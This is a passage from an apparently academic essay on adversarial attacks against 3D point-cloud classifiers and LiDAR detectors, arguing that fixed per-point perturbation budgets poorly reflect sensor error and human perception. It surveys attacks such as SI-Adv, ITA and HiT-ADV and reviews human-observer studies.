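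Depth cameras usually record smaller objects, on which the same epsilon is a shorter physical distance. An epsilon of 0.05 is several times the usual sensor error for a car but may be within it for a stool. *How the Processing Mode Influences Azure Kinect Body Tracking Results* quotes Microsoft's error figures for its Azure Kinect depth camera. The systematic error, which remains after averaging many frames, is typically below 11 mm plus 0.1% of the distance. The random error, which varies from frame to frame, has a standard deviation of up to 17 mm. At 1.5 m, the systematic limit is 12.5 mm, the same distance as 0.05 on the stool. Measured errors can be much smaller. *Evaluating the Accuracy of the Azure Kinect and Kinect v2* found a systematic error under 2 mm between 1 and 2 m. *Indoor 3D Reconstruction of Buildings via Azure Kinect RGB-D Camera* found an average distance of 8 mm between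 the camera's cloud and a laser scan of the same room, with the largest gaps along the contours of walls, doors and fittings.

Setting the budget from sensor error would justify claiming that the perturbed scan is plausible. If a scanner regularly misplaces points by 2 cm, a classifier should handle displacements of 2 cm, and nobody can reject a scan just because its points are 2 cm off. This resembles the original argument for images, except that the sensor's errors remain in a LiDAR file and reach the classifier.

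A perturbation the size of sensor noise can still be visible, because people can see sensor noise, as when a flat wall looks thick or grainy in a scan. *On-Site Sensor Recalibration of a Spinning Multi-Beam LiDAR System* describes layered misalignment on planar surfaces in data from its scanner, the one with the 2.5 cm error. Noise of that size could hide an equal perturbation in a real scan, but ModelNet40 clouds come from CAD surfaces and have no sensor noise to mask it.

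For an attack that moves neighbouring points in different directions, epsilon is better compared with a sensor's range precision than with its range accuracy. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* distinguishes range accuracy, the difference between a measured distance and a reference distance, from range precision, the scatter of the measurements. A sensor with an accuracy of ±5 cm could place a whole car 5 cm too far away without changing its shape. The comparison with precision is still imperfect because range errors lie along the laser beam, while an l-infinity budget lets points move in any direction.

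A cap on how far each point can move also doesn't match how sensors fail. Zhang, Yang and colleagues chose an average distance over a maximum one because outliers are common in 3D sensing. The sensor's error supports the size of the budget, but real errors aren't chosen to fool a network, so the attack is still unlikely to occur by accident.

### Budgets in metres

Researchers who attack LiDAR object detectors often don't need to convert epsilon to a physical length, because street scenes keep their original scale. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) tested per-point budgets of 0.5, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 cm on Waymo and on KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with an HDL-64E. They used 5 cm for adversarial training. When their attack added new points instead of moving existing ones, it could shift the new points 5 cm to 1 m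 from their starting positions.

They argue that range errors, bad weather and the vehicle's motion could plausibly cause such changes even without an attacker. To imitate range error and shaking, they separately added random noise with a standard deviation of 6 cm to each coordinate. The resulting root-mean-square displacement is 10.4 cm, which is more than the largest budget in their point-shifting attack and about four times the error measured on the HDL-64E S2. This makes the noise a severe test of robustness, but it overestimates ordinary sensor noise.

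At budgets close to the documented error, the attack had little effect on at least one detector. SECOND, which groups points into small boxes called voxels, kept 95% of its clean detection score on KITTI at 3 cm, 92% at 5 cm and 71% at 10 cm under the most damaging version of PGD that Zhang, Hou and Yuan tried on it. They found that detectors working directly on points were less robust to this attack, so these figures don't represent LiDAR detectors in general.

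The effect also depended on voxel size. With a budget of 10 cm, the more damaging of two PGD variants left SECOND with 71% of its clean score with 5 cm voxels and 90% with 20 cm voxels. A point that moves 10 cm along a grid axis always leaves a 5 cm voxel but may well stay inside a 20 cm one. For such a detector, it is therefore useful to compare ε with voxel width when judging the attack's effect, although voxel width has no bearing on what people see.

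A budget in metres has a clear meaning for an engineer, but the same distance is a larger fraction of a smaller object. A 5 cm shift is 0.020 of the example car's radius and 0.053 of the radius of a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 60 cm across. Abraha and colleagues found pedestrians and cyclists about three times as vulnerable as larger vehicles. The larger relative displacement may be part of the reason, but small objects also have fewer points, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of displacement.

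Reporting a perturbation's physical length matters even when the attack is the main interest. Chandorkar and colleagues compared older and newer detectors and found the newer ones just as vulnerable. When an attack shifted points, CenterPoint, one of the older detectors, lost 65.5% of its average precision for cars on the nuScenes dataset. The paper puts its attack budgets in an appendix, so readers have to look there to judge whether a subtle change or an obvious one caused the loss.

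### Thin parts

A perturbation that is small relative to a whole object can still be large relative to its thin parts. If a panel has thickness $t$, an attacker can move the points on both faces inwards by $\epsilon$. The faces meet when $t = 2\epsilon$ and pass each other when the panel is thinner. An airliner whose nose is 20 m from its centre has a radius of about 20 m, so $\epsilon = 0.05$ in units of that radius is 1 m. The upper and lower surfaces of the wing can then change places wherever it is less than 2 m thick, which is probably everywhere.

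Suppose a table is 1.2 m long, 80 cm wide and 75 cm high, with a top 3 cm thick and four square legs 5 cm across. Half the diagonal of its bounding box is 81 cm, so an ε of 0.05 corresponds to 4.1 cm. In normalised units, the top is 0.037 thick and the legs are 0.062 thick, both less than 2ε, which is 0.1.

The attacker could use this allowance in several ways:

- Moving the points on both faces 1.5 cm inwards collapses the tabletop into a single sheet. This takes a budget of 0.018.
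- Moving them 3 cm inwards makes the faces trade places. The cloud looks almost the same as before, although every point on them has moved by the full thickness of the top.
- Moving some points up and others down by 4.1 cm spreads them over a band 11 cm thick, nearly four times the original thickness.

All three perturbations stay within the same budget, and the third would be easy to see from the side. The neighbour-distance rule gives a smaller budget here, but it still allows opposite points to meet. The table has about 2.6 m² of surface, so 1,024 random points have a mean neighbour distance of about 2.5 cm. Two opposite points could each move that far, and they are only 3 cm apart.

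To rule out any crossing in the tabletop, ε would have to be below 0.018, or about 1.5 cm. For a table of the same size with a glass top 1 cm thick, ε would have to be below 0.006, less than an eighth of 0.05.

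## Why displacements of equal size are not equally visible

An allowed displacement can be easy to see even on an object with no thin parts. If an attacker moves every point of a plain sphere by the same distance, the result can be another perfect sphere or a ball covered in spikes, depending on the directions in which the points move. Both shapes can satisfy the same l-infinity budget, which limits only how far each point moves from its original position. In practice, the result is often closer to the spiky ball. *PWAVEP* (2026), a paper on defences, describes early adaptations of FGSM and PGD to point clouds as often leaving conspicuous outliers detached from the surface. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2024) note in *Curvature-Invariant Adversarial Attacks for 3D Point Clouds* that outliers can remain even when an attack satisfies a norm bound.

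### One sphere under one budget

A sphere of radius 1 with 1,024 evenly spread points has a spacing of about 0.111 between neighbours. If every point moves straight outwards by the full per-point bound of 0.05, the result is a sphere of radius 1.05. Someone who sees only this sphere cannot tell that the points have moved, and a program that renormalises the cloud puts every point back where it was.

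Now let neighbours move in opposite directions, one outwards and the next inwards. Their heights differ by 0.1 across a gap of 0.111. Ignoring the sphere's own slight curve, the surface between them tilts by

$$\arctan\left(\frac{2\epsilon}{s}\right) = \arctan\left(\frac{0.1}{0.111}\right) \approx 42^\circ$$

Each point has moved the same distance as before, but the sphere now looks spiky. Random sampling makes this worse, because the surface between two points at the mean nearest-neighbour distance of 0.055 would tilt by 61 degrees.

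The attacker can also slide a point along the plane tangent to the sphere at that point. This movement is at right angles to the radius, so a slide of length $\epsilon$ leaves the point $\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$ from the centre. A slide of 0.05 lifts the point only about 0.001 off the sphere.

| Distance moved | All points outwards | Neighbours in opposite directions | One slide in the tangent plane |
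|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% larger | 20° tilt | rises 0.0002 |
| 0.05 | 5% larger | 42° tilt | rises 0.001 |
| 0.16 | 16% larger | 71° tilt | rises 0.013 |
| 0.55 | 55% larger | 84° tilt | rises 0.14 |

Every change in the same row satisfies the same bound. A bound low enough to rule out the spikes would also rule out enlargements and slides that nobody could see. Slides can also be too large, since a point that slides 0.55 rises above the surface by more than the spacing between points.

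### What makes a displacement visible

Direction matters because a point that moves a distance $t$ perpendicular to the surface ends up that full distance from it, while a point that moves the same distance along a tangent ends up only about $t^2/2R$ from it, where $R$ is the surface's radius of curvature. On a flat tabletop, a point that moves sideways stays on the surface until it passes the edge.

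The enlarged sphere and the spiky one both use purely normal displacement, so direction can't explain the difference between them. They differ in whether neighbouring points move together. When the sphere grows by 0.05, the displacements of two neighbours differ by about 0.006, because they point in slightly different directions. When neighbours move in opposite directions, the displacements differ by 0.1, which is 18 times as much. Nampoothiry and colleagues penalise these differences in their attack, along with changes in the surface's normals and curvature. If the penalty squares the differences, as is usual, it is over 300 times as large for the spiky sphere as for the enlarged one.

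Local curvature determines how far a slide takes a point off the surface. On a rod of radius 0.03, such as a chair leg, a sideways slide of 0.05 leaves the point 0.028 above the surface, which nearly doubles the rod's radius at that spot. A slide of the same length along the rod doesn't change its shape. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a cylinder, and object that the curvature penalty in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) misses the difference because it averages over a point's neighbours in all directions. The penalty does detect the spikes, though. It uses the average sine of the angle between the tangent plane and the lines to a point's neighbours, which is about 0.06 on both the clean sphere and the enlarged one, but about 0.7 at the tip of a spike.

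Sliding points along the surface can be visible even when the shape stays intact, because it changes how evenly they cover the surface. With a budget of 0.05, two neighbours 0.111 apart could close to 0.011 or separate to 0.211. With a budget of 0.16, an attacker could clear a disc 0.32 across that had held six or seven points. The bare patch would stand out on an evenly sampled sphere but would be hard to notice on a randomly sampled one, which usually has several empty discs of that size already. Attackers have a reason to disturb the spacing, because a change in sampling density alone can fool a classifier, as Liu and colleagues showed using a method that needs the object's triangular mesh.

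A single ε ignores all of this. In *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize gradient-based attacks for using uniform update rules, which ignore differences between points and so produce perceptible changes. They propose one remedy that adjusts how far each point moves and another that moves only groups of points that strongly affect the classifier and are unlikely to be noticed.

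### Invisible changes that the budget forbids

A rotation of more than about three degrees exceeds the budget, as noted earlier, but the sphere looks the same at any angle. A rotated chair looks different, but nobody would think someone had altered its shape.

Resampling the surface also exceeds the budget. If a program draws 1,024 new random points from the same sphere, about 53% of the original points will have no new point within 0.05, so any pairing of old points with new ones will leave some pairs too far apart. Even with a budget of 0.16, one or two of the original points will, on average, have no new point within that distance.

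In *Hide in Thicket*, Lou, Jia and colleagues treat resampling a point cloud as benign, along with rotating, shifting or scaling it. They want adversarial objects that still work after 3D printing and scanning, and a new scan records different points from a different angle. At each step of their attack, HiT-ADV, they therefore look for the rotation, shift and scaling that weaken it most, and they also resample the cloud. Any remaining adversarial effect should then come from the object's shape. They printed objects made this way, scanned them and fooled a classifier with the scans.

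### Sliding along the surface or moving away from it

*Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) presents SI-Adv, an attack that moves each point along its tangent plane. SI-Adv estimates the surface normal at a point as the direction in which its nearest neighbours spread least. It removes the part of the gradient along that normal, takes a small step in the plane and clips the total change in each coordinate to 0.16. Then it estimates a new plane and repeats the process.

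Moving a point in small steps, each along a new plane, keeps it closer to a curved surface. On the sphere, a single slide of 0.16 lifts a point 0.013 off the surface. Covering the same distance in 23 steps of 0.007, the step size Huang and colleagues use, lifts it only about 0.0006, provided each new plane is accurate.

SI-Adv often succeeds against a filter that deletes points lying unusually far from their neighbours, which suggests that it leaves few outliers. With this filter protecting PointNet, Huang and colleagues report a success rate of 97.4%, against 12.0% for the attack by Xiang and colleagues. In later comparisons with different settings, SI-Adv succeeded less often, on 77.7% of objects in tests by Zhang and colleagues and 50.2% in those by Lou and colleagues. The filter is only a rough substitute for a viewer, because it doesn't check whether the shape looks right.

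Sliding points along the tangent plane has a different weakness on a tabletop, because the plane continues past the rim. When the table from the previous section is scaled to radius 1, a slide of 0.16 corresponds to 13 cm on the real table, so an attacker could widen the 80 cm top to 106 cm without moving any point out of the top's plane. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well at edges and corners, where the estimated normals are unreliable and points can leave the surface. They suggest taking more, smaller steps, which works on the sphere but wouldn't stop a point from sliding past the rim.

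*Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Liu and Hu, 2021) introduces the Imperceptible Transfer Attack (ITA), which moves each point only along its normal, within a narrow width that Liu and Hu set at 0.02. They argue that movement along the normals is like zooming in or out slightly, and that the narrow width keeps neighbouring points in nearly the same relative positions.

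The comparison with zooming is exact on the sphere only if all the points move together. ITA chooses a separate distance for each point, so neighbours may move in opposite directions. If two neighbours each move 0.02 in opposite directions, the surface between them tilts by 20 degrees on the sphere and by 33 degrees on the table, where evenly spread points would be only 0.062 apart. Even when the points move together, the comparison fails on thin parts. Moving every point of the table outwards by 0.02 makes it less than 3% longer but doubles the thickness of its top. The narrow width therefore seems to hide the change more than the choice of direction does.

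SI-Adv moves points along the surface, while ITA moves them along the normals, because the two methods are designed to preserve different properties. Huang and colleagues wanted to keep points on the surface, and sliding does that but can make the spacing uneven. Liu and Hu were also concerned about uneven spacing. Moving points along the normals largely preserves the spacing but shifts the surface itself.

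The better direction depends largely on curvature. On the unit sphere, a point can slide 0.20 before it rises by 0.02, the most that ITA allows. On the rod of radius 0.03 it can slide only 0.04 around the curve, and on the tabletop it never rises. Sliding is therefore better on flat and gently curved surfaces, especially if the sampling is random or the viewer sees a shaded surface instead of dots. Moving points along the normals makes more sense on tightly curved parts, or on an evenly sampled cloud where gaps would show, as long as neighbours move together, which ITA doesn't guarantee.

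Liu and Hu's measure of distortion fits poorly with their choice to move points along the normal in ITA. It counts only the part of each error along the normal, and they say that it matches perceived quality better than ordinary distances between points. A point that slides along a flat surface therefore adds no distortion, while ITA's movements count in full.

*Rethinking Perturbation Directions for Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether moving points along the normal or the tangent plane is less perceptible than following the gradient. Its method keeps points close to one of these directions rather than exactly on it.

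Zhang and colleagues still move points along the tangent plane, but favour the direction in which the surface bends least. On a cylinder, points should slide along its length rather than around it. The method also allows a small inward movement to bring a point back to the surface after a slide. On the sphere, this correction would be 0.001 after a slide of 0.05. Inside a bowl, it would have to go in the opposite direction.

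Zhang and colleagues' implementation doesn't quite match the idea. It ranks directions by how widely a point's neighbours spread and treats that spread as curvature. On a smooth, evenly sampled surface, neighbours spread about equally in all directions whether or not the surface bends, so the ranking mostly reflects small irregularities in the sampling. When they tested the two rules separately, the tangent-plane rule reduced the change in curvature, but the inward correction had almost no effect by itself.

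### Hiding a deformation where the surface is complicated

Lou and colleagues argue that people can tell when an area that should be smooth is not, but have trouble telling whether someone has altered a surface that was already complicated. A plausible change of shape can then escape notice even if it is fairly large. They therefore think it is a mistake to assume, as SI-Adv and ITA both do, that a change goes unnoticed only if the shape stays almost exactly the same.

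HiT-ADV scores each point on how much it contributes to the correct classification and on how much the curvature varies around it. It adds the two scores, picks high-scoring points from different parts of the object as centres, and moves them. Every point then moves by a weighted average of the centres' displacements, with nearby centres weighted most.

Averaging makes neighbouring points move almost together and prevents any point from moving farther than the centre that moves most. Limiting how far the centres move would therefore also enforce a per-point budget, although Lou and colleagues use penalties instead of a fixed cap. The formula as printed doesn't make the movement fade with distance, so with only one centre the whole object would shift by the same amount, which nobody would notice.

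Displacements tilt the sphere's surface much less when they vary smoothly from point to point. A Gaussian bump 0.05 high with a standard deviation of 0.3 tilts the surface by 6 degrees at its steepest, compared with 42 degrees when neighbouring points move 0.05 in opposite directions. Even a bump of the same width that is 0.16 high tilts it by only 18 degrees, slightly less than when neighbours move 0.02 in opposite directions.

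By Lou and colleagues' own argument, though, a sphere is a poor place to hide a bump, because everyone knows what a sphere looks like. Its curvature is also the same everywhere, so the score gives no good reason to prefer one spot to another. The middle of a tabletop is also a poor place, since a bump of 0.05 would be 4 cm high on the example table and would look wrong even with a gentle slope.

HiT-ADV would tend to avoid the middle of a tabletop and favour the rim, where the curvature changes from zero on the flat top to a sharp bend at the edge. But the rim is straight, so a kink in it is easy to see. Wang, Peng and colleagues likewise claim in *EIA* that people tolerate more change at edges than in flatter regions. This is more plausible for a potted plant, whose leaves could have almost any outline, than for a table. The argument depends on the shape being unpredictable, and a shape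 can have varied curvature and still be predictable. Lou and colleagues describe their view as an intuition, and their main text supports it with pictures and geometric measures, not with a test on viewers.

### Constraints on the surface itself

Several researchers limit how the surface changes, either instead of or in addition to limiting how far each point moves. In *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022) aim to keep the lengths of curves on the surface nearly the same. This is hard to optimise directly, so they penalise changes in Gaussian curvature, the product of the surface's greatest and least curvature at each point.

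A unit sphere has a Gaussian curvature of 1 everywhere. Increasing its radius by 0.05 lowers the curvature to 0.91, so the curvature penalty applies to a change that nobody can see. A flat tabletop has a Gaussian curvature of 0, which stays the same if someone bends the top into an arch or stretches it to twice its length, though anyone would notice either change. Miao and colleagues also penalise edge lengths and vertices that lie far from the middle of their neighbours, and those penalties would have to prevent such changes.

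In *Deep Manifold Attack on Point Clouds via Parameter Plane Stretching*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2023) learn how a flat plane maps onto the object's surface, then stretch the plane until the classifier fails. In *Manifold Constraints for Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds*, Tang and colleagues use a reversible network to map the cloud onto a simple shape, and constrain the attack to preserve local properties on that shape. The mapping is easy for the example sphere, because the simple shape can also be a sphere, but harder for a mug, because a sphere has no hole to match the one in the handle.

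Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible 3D Point Cloud Attacks on Lattice-based Barycentric Coordinates*, raise this objection to using a single simple shape for every object. They divide the space around the object into tetrahedra, which are smaller where the surface is more curved or the points are denser. They describe each point's position with four weights, one for each corner of the tetrahedron containing it, and the attack penalizes changes to these weights.

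The penalty for a given displacement is larger in a smaller tetrahedron, so it adapts to curvature and density, but it does less to make neighbours move together. If the tetrahedra stay fixed during the attack, the penalty for each point depends only on its own movement, and is the same whether the point moves inward or outward. The enlarged sphere and the spiky one would then receive about the same penalty.

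Tang, Du and colleagues (2024) challenge displacement limits most directly in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*. They argue that points become noticeable mainly by leaving the surface, and that somewhat larger movements are acceptable if the points stay on it. They train a denoising network to find the direction from any position back towards the surface, then add a pull in that direction to each step of the attack. The pull reduced distortion on all six of their geometric measures, and reversing it increased distortion on all six compared with using no pull.

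On the sphere, this pull would work against the spikes while leaving points free to slide around the surface. It would also work against the uniform enlargement, even though nobody could see that change. On the tabletop, unlike SI-Adv's tangent plane, it could draw back points that slide past the rim. If a point sank more than halfway through the 3 cm top, the pull would take it to the underside, where it would look like any other point. But the pull doesn't keep the points evenly spread, so a cloud can have bare patches even when every point is on the surface.

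## What imperceptible means and what has been tested on people

Researchers use "imperceptible" for at least three standards. An altered point cloud may be indistinguishable, so that a viewer can't tell it from the original. It may be unsuspicious, so that someone who sees it alone has no reason to think it was altered. Or it may only be recognisable, so that it still looks like the same kind of object. Papers often claim one standard and offer evidence for another.

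### One chair, three criteria

A chair 90 cm high, 45 cm wide and 50 cm deep has a radius of about 56 cm, so a budget of 0.05 corresponds to 2.8 cm. If an attacker moves some points of its 3 cm thick seat up and others down by that distance, the object is still recognisable as a chair. It is easy to tell apart from the original, though, because from the side the seat now fills a band 8.6 cm thick. Whether it is unsuspicious depends on what the viewer expects. It would look damaged among clean CAD models but might pass for a noisy scan among the output of a cheap depth camera.

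Now suppose the attacker leaves the seat unchanged and tilts the backrest so that its top edge moves back 2.8 cm. Chairs have backrests at many angles, so only a viewer who can compare the chair with the original could notice the change.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) draw similar distinctions in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. For changes that nobody can detect, they prefer the word "indistinguishable" because it implies a comparison with the original input. They call an input "non-suspicious" if a person would think it was real. Their term "content-preserving" is stricter than "recognisable", since an altered picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.

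Sun and colleagues had no quantitative study of human tolerance to rely on when they chose 0.05. They defend it with pictures in which the attacked objects are "still recognizable", which supports the claim that people can recognise the objects, but not that the changes are imperceptible. For a different attack in the same paper, they say the results are "almost indistinguishable by human perception", again based on pictures. This could mean that viewers can't tell the results from clean objects, or only that they can't tell them from the output of a weaker attack. The average perturbation had a whole-cloud norm of 1.62. If each cloud had 2,048 points, as the pictured ones do, that is a root-mean-square displacement of about 0.036 per point, which might be visible.

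Liu and Hu infer that their attacks are "very imperceptible to humans" because the adversarial clouds have a similar geometric structure to the originals. Similar structure doesn't establish this, since the speckled chair also has roughly the structure of the original. Lou and colleagues are clearer about their standard, which is that the shape should look plausible, even if it has changed. Testing whether people find such a shape suspicious would require viewers who haven't seen the original.

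### The argument behind the budget

Papers that use an l-infinity budget seldom spell out why staying within it matters. The reasoning seems to go like this:

1. People don't notice a change if ε is small.
2. A change that people don't notice leaves the object's class the same.
3. So if the classifier's answer changes, the new answer is an error.

The first claim is true for some ε. Gilmer and colleagues accept that sufficiently small perturbations are indistinguishable but, like Sharif and colleagues, they consider norms a poor proxy for what people see. The enlarged sphere and the spiky one from the previous section show why. Gilmer and colleagues add that detection depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search. Someone therefore has to measure whether the claim holds at 0.05 for a stated kind of perturbation and a stated way of looking.

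The claim that unnoticed changes preserve the class is more secure, because a person who can't tell two clouds apart will normally give them the same name. It is weakest for objects near the border between two classes. ModelNet40 has separate categories for vases and flower pots, and for desks and tables. The people who labelled those CAD models had more information than 1,024 points provide, and a viewer may be unable to tell which label fits even the clean cloud. A classifier that switches from "vase" to "flower pot" after a tiny change is inconsistent, but this error is less serious than calling a chair an airplane. Gilmer and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations can also fool people who see an image only briefly, so the class a person sees can depend on viewing time.

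The conclusion also requires that the classifier's first answer was right and that the object's true class did not change. As Gilmer and colleagues describe, the usual score compares the new prediction with the original object's label. If a large budget let an attacker stretch a bowl into a cup, the score would count the answer "cup" as an error even though it was correct.

The argument also doesn't need the perturbation to be imperceptible, because a changed answer is an error whenever the object's class is unchanged. The speckled chair is visibly altered but still a chair, so a classifier that calls it a piano is wrong. Recognisability is therefore enough to treat Sun and colleagues' accuracy figures as counts of real errors, but not to claim that nobody would notice the attack.

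### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues dispute the premise that attackers must hide their changes. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation and were "unable to find a compelling example". Well over fifty papers still use much the same rules, in which the attacker receives an object drawn from the data and may change it by up to ε.

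These examples show how much freedom attackers usually have. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with visible changes to see the match. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone may be alone with it and can hold up any object that works. The phone example is close to point clouds because some phones recognise faces partly from depth measurements.

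Gilmer and colleagues concede that hard-to-see changes often help an attacker, who can deny them more easily and may be able to use them for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can often still succeed with a visible one, or start from a different object.

The objection is at least as strong for LiDAR. Nobody in a moving car inspects the point cloud before the software uses it. At most, someone sees the physical object that the laser strikes. In *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, Wen, Lin and colleagues present an attack called GeoA3 and a variant meant to survive manufacture. They 3D-printed 15 successful adversarial clouds as solid objects and scanned them, and 11 of the scans still fooled PointNet. A limit on how far points move gives little idea of what a passer-by would notice about such an object under ordinary light.

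A good reply to the objection gives the budget a different purpose. On this view, ε marks out a region around each object where the correct answer is known in advance, rather than describing an attacker. Researchers can then score thousands of perturbed objects without asking people to label them again. A classifier that fails inside the region has a defect, regardless of who might exploit it. Gilmer and colleagues themselves allow that there may be good reasons unrelated to security for studying small perturbations.

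If that is the justification, ε should be the largest displacement that reliably leaves the class unchanged. This could be well above the smallest displacement people notice, and invisibility would no longer be relevant. The budget would also cover only some of the changes a classifier should handle, because a chair is still a chair after it is rotated or its surface is resampled. Anyone who claims a security risk still has to specify who is looking and what they are looking at.

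### Why noise may be easier to see on a point cloud

Wen and colleagues argue that small displacements may be noticed because a point cloud, unlike a photograph, has no texture or shading to mask them. People judge its shape mostly from the depth of the points and the object's outline, so a few stray points make the outline look noticeably spiky. Lou and colleagues make a similar argument about the lack of colour.

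A rough calculation supports the emphasis on outlines. Take the sphere of 1,024 points from the previous section and move half of the points outwards by 0.05 and half inwards. Seen from far away, a point that moves outwards appears beyond the original outline if

$$(1+\epsilon)\sin\theta > 1$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the line of sight and the direction from the centre to the point. For ε = 0.05 this holds for about 30% of the outward-moving points. Around 156 dots would therefore lie outside the circle from any viewpoint, some by nearly the full 0.05.

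A dot in the middle of the picture that moves straight towards the viewer hardly moves on the screen, and without shading nothing else reveals the bump. The lack of shading can therefore hide a change on the part of the surface facing the viewer while exposing it at the edge.

Wen and colleagues cite indirect evidence. Some of it concerns how well people identify shapes from outlines, shading, texture or motion, and suggests that they rely mostly on outlines. Another study found that visitors to an art gallery preferred gentle curves to sharp points. None of this research tested whether people detect displaced dots, and a preference for smooth shapes doesn't show that people would notice a spike 0.02 high.

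### Studies with human observers

Wen and colleagues tested their attack, GeoA3, on people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each trial showed a snapshot of a clean object and two adversarial versions, one from GeoA3 and one from the attack by Xiang and colleagues, in random order. Participants chose the version that looked more like the clean one. The researchers collected 1,500 trials from 128 people, who each did at most 30. Participants chose the GeoA3 version in 82.06% of the trials.

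This is good evidence that GeoA3 distorts objects less visibly than the older attack, whose results tend to contain outliers. It doesn't show that GeoA3's changes are hard to see, because participants had to choose one version even if both looked plainly altered. Liu and Hu inspected five objects attacked under the most difficult conditions and described GeoA3's results as "easily noticeable by humans". This is consistent with GeoA3's changes being less visible than the older attack's. The 82% also can't be converted into a value of ε, because both attacks penalize distortion without enforcing a fixed cap.

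In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) asked something closer to whether an altered object looks suspicious. In a backdoor attack, someone alters a small share of the training objects and gives them a false label, so that the trained classifier assigns that label to any object altered in the same way. Their method, IRBA, rotates and scales the object around 16 anchor points and blends the results into one smooth deformation. They compared it with two older alterations, adding a small ball of points near the object and rotating the whole object by 10 degrees.

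Twenty participants saw a mix of clean and altered objects and scored each from 1 to 5, where a higher score meant that the object was more likely to have been modified. The table gives the average scores and, in brackets, the Chamfer distances from the clean cloud, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Added ball | 10° rotation | IRBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 | 4.8 (1.16) | 2.8 (0.12) | 2.2 (0.47) |
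| ModelNet40 | 4.9 (1.14) | 1.9 (0.13) | 2.4 (0.52) |
| ShapeNetPart | 4.9 (0.86) | 1.7 (0.14) | 1.4 (0.12) |

None of these alterations is an l-infinity perturbation, so the scores can't show whether 0.05 is visible. But in these tests, people's suspicions had almost nothing to do with the size of the largest displacement, which is what the bound limits. A 10-degree rotation moves the outermost points by up to 0.17, more than three times a budget of 0.05, yet participants gave it fairly low scores. The ball displaced none of the original points but received nearly the highest possible score. Suspicion didn't always follow the Chamfer distance either. On ModelNet10, the rotated objects were closer to the originals by that measure than the IRBA objects were, but participants thought the IRBA objects less likely to have been modified.

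Gao and colleagues report no score for the clean objects, which makes the low numbers hard to interpret. The IRBA objects from ShapeNetPart averaged 1.4. If clean objects did too, participants found the IRBA objects no more suspicious than clean ones, but if clean objects averaged 1.0, participants noticed some difference. With 20 participants and only average scores reported, a difference of half a point may also be due to chance.

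*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) reports another study with 20 participants and the same five-point scale, which it describes as following IRBA's protocol. One important difference is that each of its ten groups of pictures contained a clean reference object along with five altered versions in random order, so participants could compare shapes directly. The study therefore tests less whether a shape looks suspicious and more whether people can tell it from the original. The participants were also computer science students familiar with machine learning and computer vision, who may have known better than most people what to look for.

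Research on compression and display has produced larger experiments. *Point Cloud Quality Assessment* (2020) describes 31 kinds of impairment, each at seven levels of severity. In the subjective test, 224 people rated 1,240 clouds, and each distorted cloud had at least 16 reliable scores. A study of ε needs graded levels like these, because they show how opinion changes as the distortion grows. But a viewer may notice a slight roughness and still rate the cloud highly, so a good quality score doesn't establish that the change was invisible.

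### How the display changes the answer

The quality study fixed the viewing conditions, partly because even a good point cloud shows holes if a viewer zooms in far enough, and people who don't know this would rate it lower. It drew each point as a square of size 2, large enough to leave no holes in the originals. Participants sat about 75 cm from the screen, three times the height of the drawn cloud, so the cloud was about 25 cm high.

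Under those conditions, a displacement of 0.05 on an object of radius 1 that fills the height is 6 mm on the screen. From 75 cm away, it covers about half a degree of the visual field. Normal eyesight resolves details of about one sixtieth of a degree, which here is a displacement of about 0.0017. A displacement of 0.05 across the line of sight is therefore some 30 times larger than the smallest detail the eye can resolve. If people miss it, that must be because they don't know where to look or because the dots are arranged irregularly.

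The same cloud can look better or worse depending on how large its points are drawn. On an object drawn 500 pixels across, a displacement of 0.05 is about 12 pixels, which is six times the width of a 2-pixel dot. If the dots are 28 pixels wide, about the average gap on an evenly sampled sphere, neighbouring dots merge into a continuous patch and the same displacement moves each by less than half its width. Drawing a shaded surface through the points hides movement along the surface, but it also makes every small bump change the shading, even in the middle of the picture.

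Viewpoint matters most for flat parts. The speckled chair seat looks almost untouched from directly above, because its points have moved only towards or away from the viewer. From the side, it looks like a thick band of dots. A viewer who can rotate the chair will find this angle in a few seconds, and the motion also helps them tell near points from far ones. A study that shows single snapshots, as Wen and colleagues' did, therefore makes perturbations harder to notice than one that shows several views or lets participants turn the object.

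Showing people the original for comparison causes a problem that images don't have. If a program alternates the original and altered clouds in the same position, even one displaced dot will appear to jump. But nearly all the dots will appear to jump if the program alternates the original with a new clean sample of the same surface. A useful test therefore has to measure whether people can tell the altered cloud from another clean sample of the object.

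### An experiment that would yield a threshold

A forced-choice experiment, in which people pick the altered cloud from a pair, could measure how large ε can be before they notice the change. An advantage over asking whether a single cloud looks altered is that participants can't raise their scores by suspecting every cloud.

For indistinguishability, each trial would use three random samples of the same surface. One serves as a clean reference. Of the other two, one stays clean and the attack perturbs the other, and the participant says which one differs in shape from the reference. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time. The other two criteria need different displays:

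| Criterion | What the participant sees | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A clean reference and two samples of the same chair, one perturbed | Which differs from the reference? |
| Unsuspicious | Two different chairs, one perturbed, with no reference | Which one has someone altered? |
| Recognisable | One perturbed chair | What kind of object is it? |

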